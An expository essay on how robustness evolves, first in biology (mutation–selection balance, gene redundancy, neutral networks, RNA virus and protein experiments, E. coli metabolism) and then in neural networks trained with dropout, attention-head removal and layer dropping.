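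The formula ignores how harmful the mutations are because the harm doesn't change the average fitness that the population loses to them. Suppose each mutation lowers fitness by *s*. In every generation, mutation turns a fraction U of the population into new mutants, and selection removes a fraction *s* of the mutants already there. The mutants' share, *q*, stops changing when *qs* = U. The average fitness loss is also *qs*, so it equals U whatever the value of *s*. With U = 0.001 and *s* = 0.1, 1% of individuals are mutants and each loses 10% of its fitness. With *s* = 0.01, 10% are mutants and each loses 1%. The average loss is 0.1% in both cases, and a perfect buffer can prevent no more than that. Stronger selection on a trait therefore does little to promote its buffering.

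Luck also changes how common a gene is, since some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. In a population of N individuals, luck outweighs any advantage much smaller than 1/N. Selection can therefore favor a buffer only if N is larger than about 1/U, even when the buffer has no drawbacks.

A backup for a single gene does badly on these numbers. If mutation breaks the gene once in a million births, the backup is worth one part in a million, and the population has to be larger than a million. A cost of one part in 100,000 would outweigh the benefit ten times over. Compare a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes. A chaperone that buffered a thousand such genes would be worth one part in a thousand. That is enough in a population of a few thousand, and the same cost would use up only 1% of the benefit. (Chaperones also protect proteins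 from heat, so their buffering of mutations may be a byproduct.)

Even protecting an entire genome from harmful mutations may not raise a bacterium's fitness much. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* cites an estimate by Kibota and Lynch that *E. coli* acquires at least 0.0002 harmful mutations per genome per generation. At that rate, perfect protection would raise fitness by one part in 5,000. De Visser and colleagues also think it very unlikely that one adaptation could protect the whole genome, because a trait like survival depends on several independent sets of genes.

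A buffer's advantage also depends on how the organism reproduces. In a sexual population, recombination keeps moving the buffer into new genetic backgrounds, and it immediately helps those that carry mutations. A buffer that hides half the harm then has an advantage of about U/2. In a clonal population, the buffer stays in the lineage where it arose. If it halves the harm of each mutation, mutants in that lineage become twice as common, so the average loss is still U. De Visser and colleagues note that in large clonal populations a robust healthy type gains only through back mutation, when some of its surviving mutants return to the healthy form. If the buffer itself reduces fitness, it needs a high mutation rate and a lot of back mutation to spread.

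All of this assumes that the trait is already near its best value. A buffer that hides harmful mutations may also hide helpful ones, and a trait that is still improving may become less robust. De Visser and colleagues therefore expect adaptive robustness mainly in traits that selection has held steady for a long time.

### Small populations

Krakauer and Plotkin (2002) argued that adaptive robustness can evolve in small populations, even though the requirement that N exceed 1/U seems to rule it out. In a small population, harmful mutations can become common by chance, so the average individual carries more damage than U alone would suggest, and a buffer that hides the damage is more beneficial. In large populations, selection can remove mutants without a buffer. If redundancy itself reduces fitness, these populations should evolve the opposite of a buffer, which Krakauer and Plotkin call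 antiredundancy. It makes mutations more harmful, so selection removes mutants faster and the healthy type stays common.

Broad comparisons fit Krakauer and Plotkin's argument. Redundancy is common in higher organisms, which have small populations and low mutation rates, and rarer in microbes. But *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution* reports a clear exception. When bacteria become permanent residents inside other organisms' cells, their populations shrink and their mutation rates rise. By Krakauer and Plotkin's argument, they should gain redundancy, but they lose it. The paper proposes that spare genes are less useful to these bacteria because life inside a host is predictable. If that's right, environmental variation maintains redundancy in free-living bacteria, and its origin is not adaptive in the sense used here.

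### When two genes can keep the same job

Selection also does not seem to protect backup genes from mutation. If losing either of two genes does no harm, one should eventually decay, yet redundant genes are widespread. Martin Nowak and colleagues took up this problem in *Evolution of genetic redundancy* (1997).

In a simplified version of the problem, each individual has one copy of gene A and one of gene B, either gene is enough for survival, and recombination mixes them freely. Let *a* be the fraction of A copies that are broken and *b* the fraction of B copies that are broken. A broken A is fatal only alongside a broken B, so selection removes broken copies of each gene at the rate *ab*. Mutation adds broken copies of A at the rate *u*_A and of B at the rate *u*_B. For *a* and *b* to both stay constant, *ab* must equal both *u*_A and *u*_B.

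If the two rates are unequal, this is impossible, and the gene that breaks more often disappears. If both rates are one in a million, any combination with *ab* = 0.000001 is balanced. A population with *a* = *b* = 0.001 can drift to *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.0001 because selection does not oppose the change. Drift will eventually eliminate one of the genes, but this may take a very long time, so some of the redundancy in today's genomes may not have decayed yet.

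Nowak and colleagues also found that both genes can persist indefinitely under some conditions, such as when the gene that works better also breaks more often. If A breaks three times per million births and B once, and individuals relying on B alone are 0.1% less fit, the broken fractions settle at *a* = 0.002 for A and *b* = 0.0005 for B. Selection keeps A because it works better, but A breaks so often that selection also keeps B.

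Another condition involves errors in development, in which an intact gene fails to do its job. If this happens in a fraction *e* of individuals, a second gene rescues nearly all of them and so raises fitness by about *e*, while mutation destroys it at the rate *u*. The second gene persists if *e* is larger than *u*. This condition is much easier to meet, since *e* might be one in a thousand and *u* one in a million. The organism would then survive a knockout of either gene, but because selection kept the second gene as protection against developmental errors and not mutations, the origin is congruent. Finally, a gene can persist because it also has a separate function.

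Krakauer and Nowak (1999) point out that a duplicate gene must also spread from one individual to a detectable share of the population. So even if two interchangeable genes persist for a long time, that isn't good evidence that selection favored surviving the loss of one.

### Drifting toward safe neighborhoods

Robustness can also evolve without any buffering gene, as Erik van Nimwegen and colleagues showed in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999). They considered a set of genotypes that all work equally well, with links between those that differ by a single mutation. In their model, every mutation that leads out of this set is lethal. The links form a neutral network, and a genotype's robustness is the number of working genotypes one mutation away, called its neutral neighbors.

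The smallest interesting case has three working genotypes in a row, A–B–C. A and C have one neutral neighbor each and B has two. If the population is spread evenly across them, the mean number of neutral neighbors is (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.33.

An even spread doesn't last, however. Take 1,000 individuals of each genotype, let a tenth of them mutate, and give every genotype four equally likely mutations. Of the 100 mutants that A produces, 25 become B and 75 die. B produces 25 A's and 25 C's, and 50 of its mutants die. After one generation there are

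- A: 900 + 25 = 925
- B: 900 + 25 + 25 = 950
- C: 900 + 25 = 925

B has pulled ahead although it reproduces no faster than the others, because fewer of its mutants die and it receives survivors from both sides. The shift continues until the proportions stop changing. At that point, each genotype's share must be proportional to the total share of its neighbors. Writing *x* for the share of A (and of C), *y* for the share of B, and λ for the constant of proportionality, the conditions are

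λ*x* = *y* and λ*y* = 2*x*.

Substituting one equation into the other gives λ² = 2, so λ = √2 and *y* = √2 *x*. The shares are then about 29%, 41% and 29%, and the mean number of neutral neighbors is 0.29 × 1 + 0.41 × 2 + 0.29 × 1, or about 1.41. This mean equals λ, as it does for any such network.

A higher mutation rate brings the population to equilibrium sooner, but how robust the population is at equilibrium depends only on how the network is connected. If every genotype in the network has the same number of neighbors, the population's robustness does not change.

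The population does have to be large enough to occupy several genotypes at once. With few mutations per generation, all its members share the same genotype most of the time, and the whole population occasionally moves to a neighboring one. Over time it spends equal periods on A, B and C, so its average robustness stays at 1.33. Wagner (2022) writes in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection* that the population size multiplied by the neutral mutation rate has to exceed one. He thinks some viruses and microbes meet this condition but many eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and yeast) do not.

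Recombination strengthens the effect. *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008) found that, on randomly generated neutral networks, recombination concentrates the population in regions where most neighboring genotypes work.

The deaths of mutants push the population toward B, and without mutation there would be no shift. By the definition used here, this robustness is adaptive, even though no gene exists specifically to provide it and the word "neutral" might suggest an intrinsic origin.

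### Survival of the flattest

The most direct way to test for an adaptive origin is to change the mutation rate. Claus Wilke and colleagues did this in 2001 with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, in identical environments but with a mutation rate four times as high in one population as in the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

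They then made the programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough. The slower programs were more robust. On a map where height stands for fitness, they occupied lower but flatter peaks, hence the phrase "survival of the flattest".

A hypothetical example shows how a slower-copying program can outcompete a faster one. Suppose the fast program makes 1.5 copies for every copy the slow one makes, and mutations kill 90% of the fast program's mutants but only 30% of the slow one's. If a fraction *m* of copies mutate, the surviving copies number 1.5(1 − 0.9*m*) for the fast program and 1 − 0.3*m* for the slow one. The slow program leaves more survivors when *m* is above about 0.48. Very few organisms have mutation rates near this. *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary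 forces, and robustness* likewise lists strong selection and high mutation rates among the assumptions under which robust variants can outcompete faster ones.

RNA viruses, which copy their genomes inaccurately, are the best natural candidates for direct selection for robustness. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. Population A came from an artificially assembled genome, while population B had a long history of growth in laboratory cells. They grew one clone from each population for about 100 generations in the same environment, until neither was improving noticeably.

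Several measurements suggested that B was more robust. Among 1,000 individual viruses from each population, log-fitness varied about nine times as much in A as in B. Sequencing found about twice as many mutations in B, which counts against a lower mutation rate as the reason B varied less. The researchers also let mutations accumulate in 24 lineages of each type by passing them through repeated bottlenecks of a single virus, and A's lineages lost more fitness. The estimated harm per mutation was 0.443 for A and 0.061 for B, and the estimated rates of harmful mutation did not differ significantly.

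A won in direct competition with B under normal conditions. When the researchers added a chemical that causes mutations, A's advantage shrank as the dose rose, and B won above about 30 micrograms per milliliter. A second mutagen also improved B's performance relative to A's. B carried more mutations than A after treatment, which is evidence against an alternative explanation that Sanjuán and colleagues considered, that B was better at keeping the chemical out of its genome.

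This result contradicts the classical formula for the average fitness of a clonal population, W₀e^(−U), where W₀ is the fitness of the best genotype. The formula doesn't include the harm per mutation, *s*. A had the higher W₀, and its estimated U was no higher than B's, so A should have won at any mutation rate. But the formula assumes that mutations are rare enough to ignore back mutations and individuals with several mutations. With enough mutagen, this assumption fails, and selection can favor a virus whose mutations do less harm.

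The experiment shows that selection can favor existing robustness, but not how B became robust, because B did not evolve under the mutagen. The digital organisms are more informative about how robustness arises, since their evolutionary histories differed only in the mutation rate.

A high mutation rate does not guarantee robustness. Sanjuán and colleagues describe RNA viruses as generally hypersensitive to mutation, with small, compact genomes and little redundancy. They add that large populations let selection remove harmful mutations efficiently, which is close to Krakauer and Plotkin's argument. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* (2020) reports that a plant virus became less robust to mutations and environmental change as it adapted.

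### Viruses that cover for each other

An experimenter can also leave the mutation rate alone and change how much harm mutations do. When several viruses infect the same cell, a defective virus can use proteins made by a healthy one. Its mutation then does less harm, so selection for robustness should weaken. Montville, Froissart and colleagues tested this in *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus* (2005), using phi6, a virus that infects bacteria.

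The experimenters used six virus populations descended from a single clone. Three had evolved with 0.002 viruses per bacterial cell, so about 0.1% of infected cells contained more than one virus. The other three had evolved with five viruses per cell, which raised that share to about 97%. They set these ratios every fifth generation for 300 generations and kept each population at about 500 viruses. The estimated rate of harmful mutations, U, was 0.067 per genome per generation. Each population was therefore far larger than 1/U, which is about 15, and large enough for selection to act on robustness.

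To measure robustness, Montville and colleagues took ten clones from each population and passed each of the 60 lineages through a bottleneck of one virus every day for 20 days. They expected an average of about 1.3 new mutations to become fixed in each lineage. They then compared each lineage's fitness before and after. Fitness changed less on average, and varied less between lineages, in lineages from the populations where viruses rarely shared a cell. These viruses were therefore more robust, as predicted. The difference remained when they left out one lineage with an unusually large loss of fitness.

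They also tested whether the robust viruses mutated less. On one test host, these viruses produced more mutants than the others, and on another the two groups did not differ significantly. A second test checked whether the robust viruses had started with lower fitness and so had less to lose, but the 60 starting clones were equally fit in both groups.

Montville and colleagues did not measure the ancestor's robustness, so they could not tell whether one group had gained robustness or the other had lost it. They thought loss was more likely, because 300 generations is probably too short for new protective interactions between genes to evolve. If they were right, the experiment shows that robustness declines when mutations matter less, which would be good evidence that selection maintains robustness but weaker evidence that selection created it. Even the evidence for maintenance is incomplete,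 because genes that help a virus share a cell might reduce its robustness as a side effect.

### Proteins in large and small populations

Van Nimwegen's model also predicts that, at the same mutation rate, a large, varied population should become more robust than a small, uniform one. Jesse Bloom and colleagues tested this in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007).

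Researchers evolved cytochrome P450 proteins, a family of enzymes, in populations of different sizes. The mutation rate and selection pressure were the same in every population, and a protein only had to keep working to survive. Proteins from the larger population tolerated mutations better. They were also more stable, meaning they held their folded shape more firmly, so a mutation that weakened the fold was less likely to ruin it.

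This is probably the cleanest evidence for an adaptive origin of robustness in biological molecules. Stability also protects a protein against heat, so robustness in a wild protein could have a congruent origin. Here, the researchers kept conditions equal across the populations, which leaves population size as the cause. In the three-genotype example, the small population corresponds to 1.33 and the large one to 1.41. However, the experiment concerns single proteins under laboratory mutation rates. For the same process to produce a bigger gain in a whole organism, the population would need plenty of neutral mutations.

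Robustness can evolve more easily when the mutation responsible also has an immediate benefit. Wagner describes an experiment on a yellow fluorescent protein. In some populations, his group let only the brightest 20% of cells survive, and in others, any cell that glowed yellow. After four generations, they selected all the populations for green fluorescence. The populations that had been under strong selection turned green faster and glowed more intensely. They had acquired mutations that helped the protein fold, which made it both brighter and more robust.

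Strong selection mattered here because the folding mutations made the protein brighter immediately, whereas a mutation that did nothing but buffer the protein would help only after another mutation occurred. Wagner calculates that robustness accounted for more than 75% of each mutation's benefit to the later evolution of green fluorescence. That figure measures how useful the robustness was later and doesn't show that selection for robustness produced most of it. Wagner acknowledges that part of the robustness was a byproduct of selection for brightness.

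More recent work suggests that selection for robustness can also remove parts. In *Genome Streamlining*, a 2024 study of simulated organisms, genomes shrank when either the mutation rate or the population size was increased. The study attributes this to selection for replicative robustness, the proportion of an individual's offspring that acquire no new harmful mutation. A shorter genome suffers fewer mutations, and even noncoding DNA is harmful if it leads to large rearrangements. Larger populations lost only noncoding DNA, while higher mutation rates reduced coding DNA too. A high mutation rate may therefore leave organisms with fewer redundant genes, so the number of such genes is a poor measure of how strongly selection has favored robustness.

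### Ten thousand generations of *E. coli*

Elena and Lenski's experiment (2001) with 12 insertion mutations is the main negative result. The evolved bacteria had either gained no robustness or gained it only against the kinds of mutation that occurred in them naturally.

It is unsurprising that they gained none. These bacteria reproduce clonally, and at Kibota and Lynch's minimum rate of harmful mutation, a perfect buffer for the whole genome, with no disadvantages, would have an advantage of 0.0002 per generation. Over 10,000 generations it would become about e² ≈ 7 times as common compared with its competitors. A new mutation starts in one cell among millions, so it would still be extremely rare at the end. But the true rate of harmful mutations could be higher. Estimates for *all* mutations in *E. coli* reach 0.005 per genome per generation, and if most of these were harmful, a perfect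 buffer would have had ample time to take over. A realistic buffer would take longer, because it would be imperfect and would first have to arise.

The other reading is hard to dismiss because an insertion usually disrupts a gene completely, while many natural mutations change a single letter of DNA and only weaken the gene's product. A more stable protein can tolerate such a weakening, but the added stability doesn't help if the cell cannot make the protein at all. A test of only twelve insertions could also miss a small gain in robustness. Deciding between the two readings would require letting natural mutations accumulate in both the evolved strain and the ancestor, as Montville and colleagues did with their two groups of viruses.

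So the negative result sets an upper bound on how much robustness against gene disruption can evolve in 10,000 generations of clonal growth, but it provides little evidence about what selection could do over the much longer history of the species.

### Is the robustness of *E. coli* metabolism adaptive?

Ho and Zhang (2016), in *Adaptive Genetic Robustness of Escherichia coli Metabolic Fluxes*, tried to answer the longer-term question with computer models. They treated the flux of each metabolic reaction, the rate at which it converts material, as a separate trait. They predicted how the fluxes would change after mutations and after environmental changes, both in a model of *E. coli* and in random networks that could also support growth.

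They gave three pieces of evidence for an adaptive origin. Fluxes in *E. coli* were more robust to mutation than fluxes in the random networks, which counts against a purely intrinsic origin. More important fluxes were more robust, and this relationship was stronger in *E. coli* than in the random networks. The relationship also remained after they controlled for robustness to the environment, which counts against a congruent origin.

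The comparison with random networks is the most useful part of Ho and Zhang's work, but in *Evolutionary Plasticity and Innovations in Complex Metabolic Reaction Networks*, *E. coli*'s robustness looked typical of networks that can live on the same foods. The two findings may be compatible, because that study tested whether a network could still sustain life after losing a reaction, while Ho and Zhang examined how far the individual fluxes moved. A cell might be no better than a random network at surviving the loss of a reaction and still keep its important fluxes steadier.

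Selection may explain little of the robustness of metabolic networks, at least when robustness is measured by survival. *Genotype networks in metabolic reaction spaces* (2010) sampled 1,000 random viable networks, each with 831 reactions, the same number as in the *E. coli* model, and found that robustness varied very little among them. *E. coli* scored 0.745 on glucose, where a score of 1 would mean that it could lose any single reaction and live. With so little variation, a small difference between *E. coli* and the average network could be statistically significant without being biologically important.

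Ho and Zhang's second finding, a correlation between importance and robustness, is awkward for their conclusion because the standard theory of adaptive robustness doesn't predict it. Under that theory, once mutation and selection balance, stronger selection on a trait does little to promote its buffering. *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome* (2007) reported that the robustness of a yeast gene's activity to environmental change was related to the gene's importance for fitness, but robustness to mutation was not. Mutational robustness was related instead to the gene's position in the network of interacting proteins, and the paper interpreted this pattern as a sign of direct selection. Both papers argue for an adaptive origin, but Ho and Zhang rely on a correlation between importance and mutational robustness, while the 2007 paper relies partly on the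 absence of one. Either at least one of these results must be a poor test of adaptive origin, or the conditions that the theory assumes must differ between the two cases.

*Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* (2020) criticizes Ho and Zhang on other grounds. They used a single model of one *E. coli* strain. They also assumed that after a mutation the cell adjusts its fluxes as little as possible from a state of optimal growth, which the paper considers a source of bias. The paper's own method counts the combinations of lost reactions that make growth impossible by any route, and from this calculates the probability that random mutations will be lethal, without making that assumption. The paper applies it to 489 models of bacteria and fungi.

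They agreed with Ho and Zhang that the ability to live on more foods did not explain genetic robustness. Within each group of models, organisms with more of this environmental flexibility were no more robust to mutation. This result counts against one congruent explanation but does not support an adaptive one, because genetic robustness might still be a byproduct of robustness to some other disturbance, such as heat, or of the way metabolism works. The method also tests only whether growth remains possible, so it cannot confirm or refute a claim about how steady the fluxes are.

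Ho and Zhang showed that selection for robustness could explain *E. coli*'s steady fluxes, but their evidence is weaker than that from the digital organisms and the P450 proteins, where researchers changed the mutation rate or the population size and saw robustness change too. Researchers can't repeat the evolution of *E. coli*'s metabolism with fewer mutations, so the conclusion depends on whether the random networks are a fair substitute for its ancestors.

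## Networks trained while parts are removed: dropout

Dropout is the clearest case of adaptive pressure for robustness in neural networks, because it directly trains the network to work with parts missing. The open questions are how much redundancy this produces and whether it protects against losses that did not occur in training.

### What dropout was for

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to reduce overfitting rather than to make networks robust to the loss of units. A large network trained on few examples tends to overfit, doing well on those examples and poorly on new ones. They blamed co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with several specific others. They therefore switched off each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) with a probability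 of one half at each presentation of a training example, so that no unit could depend on a particular partner. The best published result for a standard network on 10,000 handwritten digits was 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (*Dropout*, 2014) say that a theory about the role of sex in evolution partly motivated the method. Sexual reproduction keeps combining a gene with different genes, so one that works well with many others should do better in the long run than one that needs a particular set. The analogy is closer to recombination than to a knockout, because the gene stays and the genes around it change.

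Engineers adopted dropout because it improved accuracy on new data, and most had no interest in whether the finished network would still work after damage. Robustness to missing units still counts as adaptive here, because the definition depends on what lowered the training loss, not on what the engineer wanted.

### The objective, and when a backup pays

Let *m* be a mask, a list with a 1 for each unit that stays and a 0 for each unit that goes, and let *p* be the probability of keeping a unit. The dropout rate is 1 − *p*. Srivastava and colleagues describe training with dropout as minimizing an expected loss, which one can write as

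E[L(θ, m)] = Σ P(m) L(θ, m),

where the sum runs over all possible masks. A network with *n* units has 2ⁿ masks, far too many to try, so the computer draws a new one at random for each training example. The intact network is only one term in this sum. With 100 units and a dropout rate of 10%, all the units are present for about one example in 38,000.

Dropout minimizes the average error over random removals, so a rare combination of removals can make the network fail badly without raising that average much. Some earlier methods instead let an adversary choose which inputs to delete, which trains the network for the worst case.

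Suppose that a part goes missing with probability *r*. Its absence raises the loss by D if there is no backup and by a smaller amount D′ if there is one. The backup also has a cost *c*, perhaps because it occupies units that could have represented something else. Having the backup lowers the expected loss if

r(D − D′) > c.

This resembles the value of a buffering gene, U − *c*, except that it also depends on the size of the damage. If a part fails 10% of the time and the backup avoids damage of 0.5, the backup is worth having if its disadvantage is below 0.05. If nothing is ever removed, *r* is zero, so there is no direct reward, however bad the damage would have been.

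Dropout can remove the backup as well as the main part. If each is dropped independently at rate *r*, the backup helps only when the main part is missing and the backup is present, which happens with probability *r*(1 − *r*). This probability is 9% at a dropout rate of 10% and reaches its maximum of 25% at a rate of 50%. Above 50%, more dropout makes a single backup less useful.

### Two weights that must sum to 1

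A minimal example has two units that always carry the same value, *x* = 1, and an output *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x* that should also equal 1. Without dropout, any pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The pair that ordinary gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights.

Now let dropout keep each unit 90% of the time and divide the surviving values by 0.9, so that the average output stays the same. The squared errors are:

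| Units present | Probability | Error with (1, 0) | Error with (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Only the first | 9% | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Only the second | 9% | 1 | 0.198 |
| Neither | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.111** | **0.056** |

Sharing the work makes some error more likely, since there are now two units whose loss matters, but it makes the typical error much smaller. Srivastava and colleagues derived the general rule for linear regression. For these two weights, it gives an expected error of

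(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + ((1 − p)/p)(w₁² + w₂²).

The first term is zero when the weights sum to 1. The second is the penalty that dropout adds, and with *p* = 0.9 its coefficient is 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Because the weights are squared, the penalty for a given sum is smallest when they are equal.

Suppose a researcher removes one of the used units after training and does not rescale the other. The network with weights (1, 0) then outputs 0, a squared error of 1. The network with weights (0.5, 0.5) outputs 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. Dropout has reduced the error caused by the removal by three quarters. It has not produced a backup in the sense used here, because the surviving unit contributes 0.5 both before and after the loss. The output falls by exactly the missing unit's direct effect, so self-repair is zero.

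A real backup would reduce the expected error further. If a later part of the network could double the remaining unit's weight whenever the other unit was missing, the output would be wrong only when both were missing, and the expected error would fall from 0.056 to 0.01. A fixed weighted sum cannot do this, but a network with further layers might. So dropout favors both sharing and backups, and which of them appears depends on what the architecture can express.

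Evenly spread weights are not enough to show that training rewarded a network for surviving a loss. Srivastava and colleagues point out that dropout in linear regression is equivalent, on average, to ridge regression, which penalizes large squared weights. Ridge regression also favors (0.5, 0.5), although it never removes anything.

### Copies or shared work?

Srivastava and colleagues expected units in the same layer to learn different things even under dropout. A network could instead fill up with copies of its most useful units, but they called this a poor solution, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. Repetition works, but a code that mixes the parts of the message can give the same protection while sending less.

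Srivastava et al. (2014) compared two networks trained to reconstruct images of digits, one with 50% dropout and one without, and found similar reconstruction errors. In the dropout network, individual units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots. In the other network, most single units detected nothing recognizable and made sense only in combination. When units are useful on their own, losing one does less harm to the units that work with it, even if the network has no duplicate of the lost unit.

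Some later results look more like duplication. In *Stochastic Attention Head Removal*, Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020) trained speech-recognition transformers while removing whole attention heads at random. Heads in the same layer attended to more similar places than heads in a model trained without removal. The models recognized new speech better, although their training loss was higher. Zhang and colleagues interpret the similarity as a sign that every head had learned the most essential patterns and could still learn some of its own. They did not remove heads from the finished models, so the overlap is only suggestive evidence of protection against losing a head.

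In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) analyze a case where the overlap can be tracked exactly. A student network with a single hidden layer learns from examples labeled by a fixed teacher network of the same kind. Early in training, every student unit resembles every teacher unit equally. Without dropout this state is unstable, and each student unit eventually specializes in one teacher unit. When the two networks have the same number of units and the learning rate is small, there is a critical dropout rate above which the student units never specialize, and each continues to resemble all the teacher units.

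Mori and Mignacco also studied two student units learning from a single teacher unit with noisy labels. Training with a 32% dropout rate made the random errors in the two units' weights less alike, so the errors partly canceled when the network added the units' outputs. Each unit matched the teacher less closely than without dropout, but the network performed better. Although the two units did the same job, they made different errors, whereas exact copies would have made the same ones.

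### Beyond the rate of loss in training

If dropout produces just enough redundancy to cover the losses that occur in training, robustness should end abruptly once more units are removed than were ever removed in training. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argued in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a network with enough capacity can become robust to dropout by copying information from one unit to several others, but that training does not favor more copies than the dropout rate requires.

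Morcos and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Some networks learned from the correct labels, and others from randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain no pattern, so those networks had to memorize the images one by one. The researchers then deleted units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images.

All the networks lost little accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that rate, networks that had memorized random labels soon began to fail, as expected from the argument. Networks trained on correct labels were much less sensitive to further deletions and were about equally robust whether the dropout rate had been 10%, 20% or 30%.

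The memorizing networks fit the pattern expected of adaptive robustness, because their protection closely follows the losses they experienced. Tripling the rate of loss made no clear difference to the other networks, which suggests that much of their robustness had another source. Morcos and colleagues offer a likely explanation. A network that has found a real pattern uses less of its capacity than one that stores every answer separately, so a random deletion is less likely to hit something important. Among 200 image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, data order and learning rate, those that did best on new images also tended to be the most robust to deletion.

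The comparison did not include a network trained without dropout, which is the most important one under the test set out earlier, so it cannot show how much robustness dropout added to the networks trained on correct labels. Networks from the paper's other digit experiments would not be a fair substitute, because they trained for 640 passes through the data and the dropout networks trained for 5,000.

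### Beyond the kind of loss in training

Dropout in one layer may not make the layer next to it more robust. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with five convolutional layers, trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. A unit in these layers is a detector that the network applies across the whole image. Removing one detector that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points. They therefore measured each unit's importance by the largest drop in accuracy that removing it caused in any single class.

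They then trained a version with 50% dropout added to the fifth layer. For every unit in that layer, the largest drop in any class became much smaller. In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, it became larger, so the protection did not extend even one layer back. Zhou and colleagues describe the change in the fourth layer as compensation for the dropout above it. The version with dropout was also 2% less accurate when intact, a penalty of the kind that *c* stands for. This single comparison is not enough to show that dropout always makes neighboring layers more fragile.

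The size of the missing part matters too. If an attention head outputs 64 numbers and dropout removed each one independently 10% of the time, all 64 would be removed together only once in 10⁶⁴ examples, so training would never select for surviving the loss of the whole head. It would select for tolerating slight damage to the head, and that tolerance might or might not extend to losing the head entirely. This weakens the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, since that model's dropout removed individual numbers, not whole heads.

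Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduled DropHead*, trained a large English-to-German translation model with 16 heads per layer, dropping whole heads at a rate of 0.2. The rate was constant in one version. In the "scheduled" version, it started high, fell to zero early in training and then rose again. After training, they found the dominant head in each layer, the one whose removal did the most harm, and recorded how much the translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations) fell without it.

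| Type of head | Ordinary training | DropHead | Scheduled DropHead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder heads, reading the source sentence | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Decoder heads that look at the source sentence | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Decoder heads that look at the translation so far | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Scheduled DropHead reduced the damage by about 40% for the first type, a third for the second and a fifth for the third. The ordinary model is a useful control because it was also trained with dropout, at a rate of 0.3 in its feed-forward layers (the transformer's MLP blocks). The DropHead models had a lower rate in those layers, 0.2, yet removing a head damaged them less. Dropping heads during training therefore protected against the loss of a head in a way that dropping neurons had not.

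Spreading the same work over more heads could also explain these smaller losses, but the paper's pruning test makes this less likely. When the researchers removed increasing shares of all the heads, starting with the least important, the DropHead models kept their scores better than the ordinary model. Before pruning, the DropHead models scored 29.2 with a constant rate and 29.4 with the schedule, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary model, so dropping heads during training did not visibly lower the score on this task.

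The schedule's result is slightly puzzling if robustness follows the rate of loss. If its peak was the same 0.2, the schedule removed heads only half as often on average as the constant rate did, yet it protected them slightly better. The paper explains that the schedule starts high because a few heads come to dominate very early in training. The timing of the losses may therefore matter as well as their number.

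Engineers can also drop whole layers during training. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) introduced a method for this called LayerDrop and discusses ways to prune the finished model. But Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from image networks that had been trained without dropping layers, and for most layers they saw no noticeable change. These networks add each layer's output to a running sum, as transformers do. In a network without that design, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the test on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. When a model trained with LayerDrop survives the loss of one layer, LayerDrop can therefore be credited only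 with robustness beyond what the architecture provides without it.

### What redundancy costs in features

Redundancy uses capacity. A layer of 16 neurons can hold 16 features without interference if each has a neuron to itself, but only 8 if each needs two. A layer of 128 neurons could hold the same 16 features twice and have 96 neurons left. On this reasoning, dropout should harm narrow networks the most.

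Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested how dropout changes the number of features in a layer. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. If feature *i* accounts for a share *s*ᵢ of the total activity, the number of effective features is

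F = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ).

Ten equally active features give F = 10. If one of the ten accounts for nearly all the activity, F is close to 1. F therefore gives little weight to features the network hardly uses.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks with a hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons on three tasks. Each task was to decide whether a set of four bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. As they raised the dropout rate in steps from 0 to 90%, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The drop was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones, as the capacity argument predicts. They propose that dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features, and that the network loses the less essential ones.

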